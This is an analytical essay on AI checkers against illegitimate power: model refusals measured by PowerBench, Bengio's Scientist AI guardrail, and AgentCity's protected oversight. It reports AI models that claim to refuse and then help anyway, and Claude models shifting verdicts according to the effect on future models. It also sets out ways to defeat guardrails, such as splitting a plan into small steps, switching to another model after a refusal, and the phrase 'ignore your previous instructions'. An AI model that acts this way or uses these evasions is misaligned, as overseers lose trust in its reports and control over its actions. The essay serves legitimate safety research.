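A checker that competes for anything, even points, may quibble to win them or sell its silence for more. Some designs avoid the competition. A model can decline to do a wrongdoer's work, a predictor without goals can estimate how much harm an action would cause, or people can protect a checker's position so that it has nothing to defend. Each approach covers some of the four jobs of a check better than others:

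| Job | Refusing to help | Predicting harm | A position others protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing wrongdoing | Only in requests the model receives | Covers every action sent to the predictor | Depends on the checker |
| Acting on it | Withholds the model's own help | Ordinary software blocks the action | Depends on the checker |
| Withstanding threats or removal | The model can hold firm, but the wrongdoer can use another | Threats have no effect, but an operator can switch the predictor off | Covered, if the protectors are honest |
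| Refusing a deal | Depends on the model's values | Covered, if the predictor really has no goals | Partly covered, since outsiders control what the checker can receive |

### Refusing to take part

People who seize power illegally have usually needed soldiers to follow their orders and clerks to process them. If enough of these helpers refuse, the attempt fails. AI systems that did the same work would remove this obstacle, unless they refused too.

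In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values it wants Claude to have. In a passage quoted in the law professor Gilad Abiri's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters and an employee who won't break antitrust law. It asks Claude to turn down any request to help someone concentrate power illegitimately, including a request from Anthropic itself.

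Refusing takes no ambition, since the model gains nothing by it. A model can decline a task and still let its developer replace it, which eases the trade-off between firmness and safety. But a refusal blocks only the model's own part in the plan. It doesn't expose the wrongdoer or stop him from asking another model. Elliot Richardson's refusal to fire the Watergate prosecutor didn't save the prosecutor's job. Nixon backed down only after a public outcry, which a refusal in a private chat doesn't cause.

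*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 models from American and Chinese developers refuse requests that would shift power. Its 576 requests were single messages that asked for help without naming a method. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without reducing anyone else's, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of requests to take power from someone. For requests to take power, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the target was one person to 41.3% when it was a whole society.

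Models therefore seem to respond to the kind of wrong the constitution describes, but they still gave at least some help with most of the requests aimed at a society. Some of that help may have been harmless, because the researchers didn't sort the requests by legitimacy, and one of the eight settings was fiction. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, which might have changed some answers.

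Average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2% across models, counting refusals of control requests that shifted nobody's power. A wrongdoer refused by one model can therefore try another, which is much easier than replacing a soldier who refuses. Suppose a plot needs ten separate tasks, and models refuse each one 41.3% of the time, independently. The plotter has about a 0.5% chance of getting all ten done at the first attempt. If he can take each refused task to two more models, his chance rises to 48%.

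When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three kinds of power-shifting request, and rose less for the control requests. This is mildly reassuring about collusion between AI systems, though a dishonest AI system could get around it by pretending to be human.

Refusal may be weakest when the wrongdoer is the operator, who writes the model's standing instructions. *AuAu* (2026) audited 17 models for authoritarian tendencies and found that a simple authoritarian standing instruction greatly strengthened those tendencies. Only two models were robust. A model can also say it refuses and then help anyway. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), a small exploratory study, one request concerned a government tool for suppressing protests. The model wrote that it couldn't help identify dissidents, then described how such a system would combine camera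 footage, phone records and social media to find the organisers.

The constitution doesn't cover every Claude model, either. Anthropic wrote it for the models it offers to the general public, and told *Time* that models for the US military wouldn't necessarily train on it. Abiri objects that this leaves out military use, where the comparison with a soldier is most literal. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Those limits came from a contract rather than the model's values, and Abiri argues that public institutions should make such decisions. An essay on the legal site Lawfare adds that a constitution normally divides power and limits rulers, which Anthropic's document isn't meant to do.

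### Predicting harm with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who co-leads the non-profit LawZero, and several colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would try to understand the world without trying to change it. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain that agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act. They aim to design an intelligent system while limiting its goals and its means to act.

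The Scientist AI could check another AI system's proposed action in three steps:

1. It works out the plausible meanings of a safety rule, such as "do not cause serious injury".
2. It estimates the probability that the action would break the rule under at least one of those meanings.
3. If the estimate is above a set threshold, ordinary software blocks the action.

The predictor doesn't need a motive to report wrongdoing, because the software acts on whatever number the predictor produces. If the predictor has no preferences, nobody can threaten or bribe it.

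Much of the Scientist AI's design is meant to keep it from having goals. An ordinary language model imitates ambitious people, as Claude did when it wrote David's lukewarm reference for Linda. The Scientist AI's training data would instead record that David wrote such a reference, and the predictor would have to explain why. It might infer that David probably wanted the job himself. The predictor would then treat ambition as a fact about David and have no reason to copy it.

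*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a requirement called consequence invariance. Training scores the predictor on how well it explains a fixed set of data, and never on what happens after people use its predictions. The predictor may forecast that publishing its answer would start a bank run, but training has never rewarded it for starting or preventing one.

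In the experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude models changed their verdicts according to the effect on future models. A disinterested predictor should give the same verdict whatever the effect. Researchers could run the same test on a real predictor, although passing it wouldn't prove that the predictor had no goals.

The 2026 version of the guardrail compares *p*₁, the chance of harm if an action goes ahead, with *p*₀, the chance if the guardrail blocks it. It blocks the action when

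ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)) ≥ *α*

where *α* is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose *α* is 1, and the chance of a serious data leak is 0.1% if the guardrail blocks the action. An action that raises the chance to 1% scores 2.3, so the guardrail blocks it. An action that raises it only to 0.2% scores 0.7 and goes through. But five such actions in a row, each doubling the odds, bring the risk to about 3%. A patient wrongdoer could exploit this by splitting a plan into small steps. Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest a risk budget for the whole series of actions.

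An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), tested several guardrails on a simulated agent that could die if it chose a harmful action. One guardrail averaged over the possible theories of the agent's world. It prevented every death when the threshold for blocking an action was low, but the agent often died when the threshold was higher. With some settings, another guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing harm.

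### Whether a useful predictor stays free of goals

Predictions can change the world even if the predictor has no goals. If a trusted system announced a 90% chance that a bank would fail, customers might withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A forecast of 5% might reassure them and be just as accurate. A predictor that could choose between these forecasts would have influence over whether the bank failed. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice to separate code that follows explicit rules people can audit.

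A predictor might also acquire goals by accident during training. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the case against this. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and training gives it no push in that direction. Bengio and colleagues turn this into a theorem:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

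They group randomly initialised predictors by the size of their errors and define *R* as the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

They use the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate why *R* might be tiny. Harming 100 users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical moments with each of them. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 mistakes is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

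That reassurance depends almost entirely on the mistakes being independent, though. A single false belief, such as the belief that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and the share might then be closer to one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues could reply that such a broad error would make the predictor noticeably less accurate, so training would tend to remove it. That seems plausible for errors that the training data can expose, but less so for errors about situations that have never happened.

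Nobody can currently calculate *C* or *R*. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical, but it describes how the argument could be tested by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network might have beliefs it can't put into words, so a hidden goal could in principle persist even if the network's explanations were sensible.

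A bigger worry may be that many users will ask the predictor for plans as well as probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that this could bring back the risks of goal-seeking, even without a reward. LawZero is already researching agents built on the predictor, but its safety argument doesn't cover them. The 2025 paper also proposes adapting existing language models as guardrails in the short term. Those models learned by imitating people, so they lack the feature that is supposed to prevent ambition.

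The argument doesn't cover deliberate attempts to mislead the predictor either, which a system under inspection might well make. Bengio and colleagues expect the design to give some protection, because the predictor would treat "ignore your previous instructions" as something somebody wrote rather than as an order. They leave this for future work.

Even a perfect predictor couldn't stop an operator from disconnecting it or raising *α*. It would have no preference about either, so it wouldn't object, and somebody else would have to keep it in place.

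### Letting others protect the checker's position

People or fixed rules could control an AI checker's access, budget and appointment, much as the Constitution protects federal judges' pay.

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose an arrangement like this for an economy of AI agents with many different owners. It has three branches:

- **Legislation.** Agents propose and vote on the rules for each project, such as its budget and deadlines. These rules become smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain that run as written and that anyone can read.
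- **Execution.** Agents compete for the work, and software carries it out within the contracts.
- **Adjudication.** Every agent has a registered human owner, who bears the penalty if it misbehaves. A panel of people can freeze agents, order penalties and amend the basic rules.

The agents decide what work to do, but humans set the terms for judging it, including how quickly an agent's reputation changes and how large a deposit it must pay. "Clerk" agents handle some of the oversight by registering identities, supplying evidence and inspecting the process. They can't vote, make rules or hold a financial stake, and human-written contracts fix their powers. Unlike Madison's ambitious senator, a clerk therefore has no reason to campaign for its post or guard it.

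Other parts of the design do not depend on anybody's motives. An agent must submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its records before anyone evaluates its work, so it can't rewrite them later without being detected. Software freezes the work, without waiting for a person, if the agent's behaviour departs sharply from its usual pattern.

The human panel then becomes the obvious target for a wrongdoer. Ruan and Zhang require each panel member to put down a deposit that they can lose for misconduct. On a $1 million project with seven members, each would deposit about $143,000, so buying the five votes needed for a two-thirds majority would cost at least $714,000. Ruan and Zhang conclude that bribery would be economically irrational, but that is true only if the briber stands to gain less than $714,000. Someone who could take the whole $1 million would still profit. A member who expected not to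 be caught might also accept much less than the deposit.

When Ruan and Zhang published the design, they had run only pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts, and their main experiments were still in progress. They predicted in advance, among other things, that agents under the full system would complete more than 80% of project milestones, compared with less than 40% without any governance. They plan to add 15 hostile agents to a population of 200 halfway through the main experiment. Five of the 15 will vote identically, which Ruan and Zhang acknowledge is the easiest form of collusion to detect.

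Even if every prediction comes true, the experiment won't show whether a clerk stays honest under pressure or whether real people would step in to protect it. These questions matter most for a protected checker, but the experiment assumes the clerks are trustworthy and replaces the human panel with a program that follows fixed rules.

*A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment* (Chang, 2025) also bases its design on the three branches of government. A language model acts as the executive and generates answers. A component called DIKE acts as the legislature and sets ethical guardrails, and another called ERIS acts as the judiciary and interprets those guardrails in context. The system also learns to link emotions to ways of writing, so that it can adjust a model's language by adjusting the emotion behind it.

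Chang reports that in adversarial tests, DIKE and ERIS steer the model's language towards ethical outcomes while the three components stay independent. This supports the idea that separate components can guide a model without competing with it for power. But the ability to guide language doesn't protect a component from being removed. DIKE and ERIS would keep their roles only as long as whoever runs the system wanted them there, so the framework needs outside protection as much as the Scientist AI does.

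That protection fails when whoever provides it is the wrongdoer. An AI company that trains, funds and runs a checker for its own models could remove it as easily as Arthur Andersen took Carl Bass off Enron matters. Rules that nobody can change aren't a full answer, because they would also protect a checker that starts approving everything, and somebody has to be able to replace it. Ruan and Zhang accept that their own design has no defence if the human panel is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile.

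Dividing control over the checker would make abuse harder. For example, the company could run the checker while an outside body approved any change to the checker's access or budget, and a public log recorded each change so that others could notice interference. The members of that body would need a reason to stand up to the company, and either a sense of duty or rivalry with the company would be enough. People already have these motives, so nobody would need to train them into an AI system.
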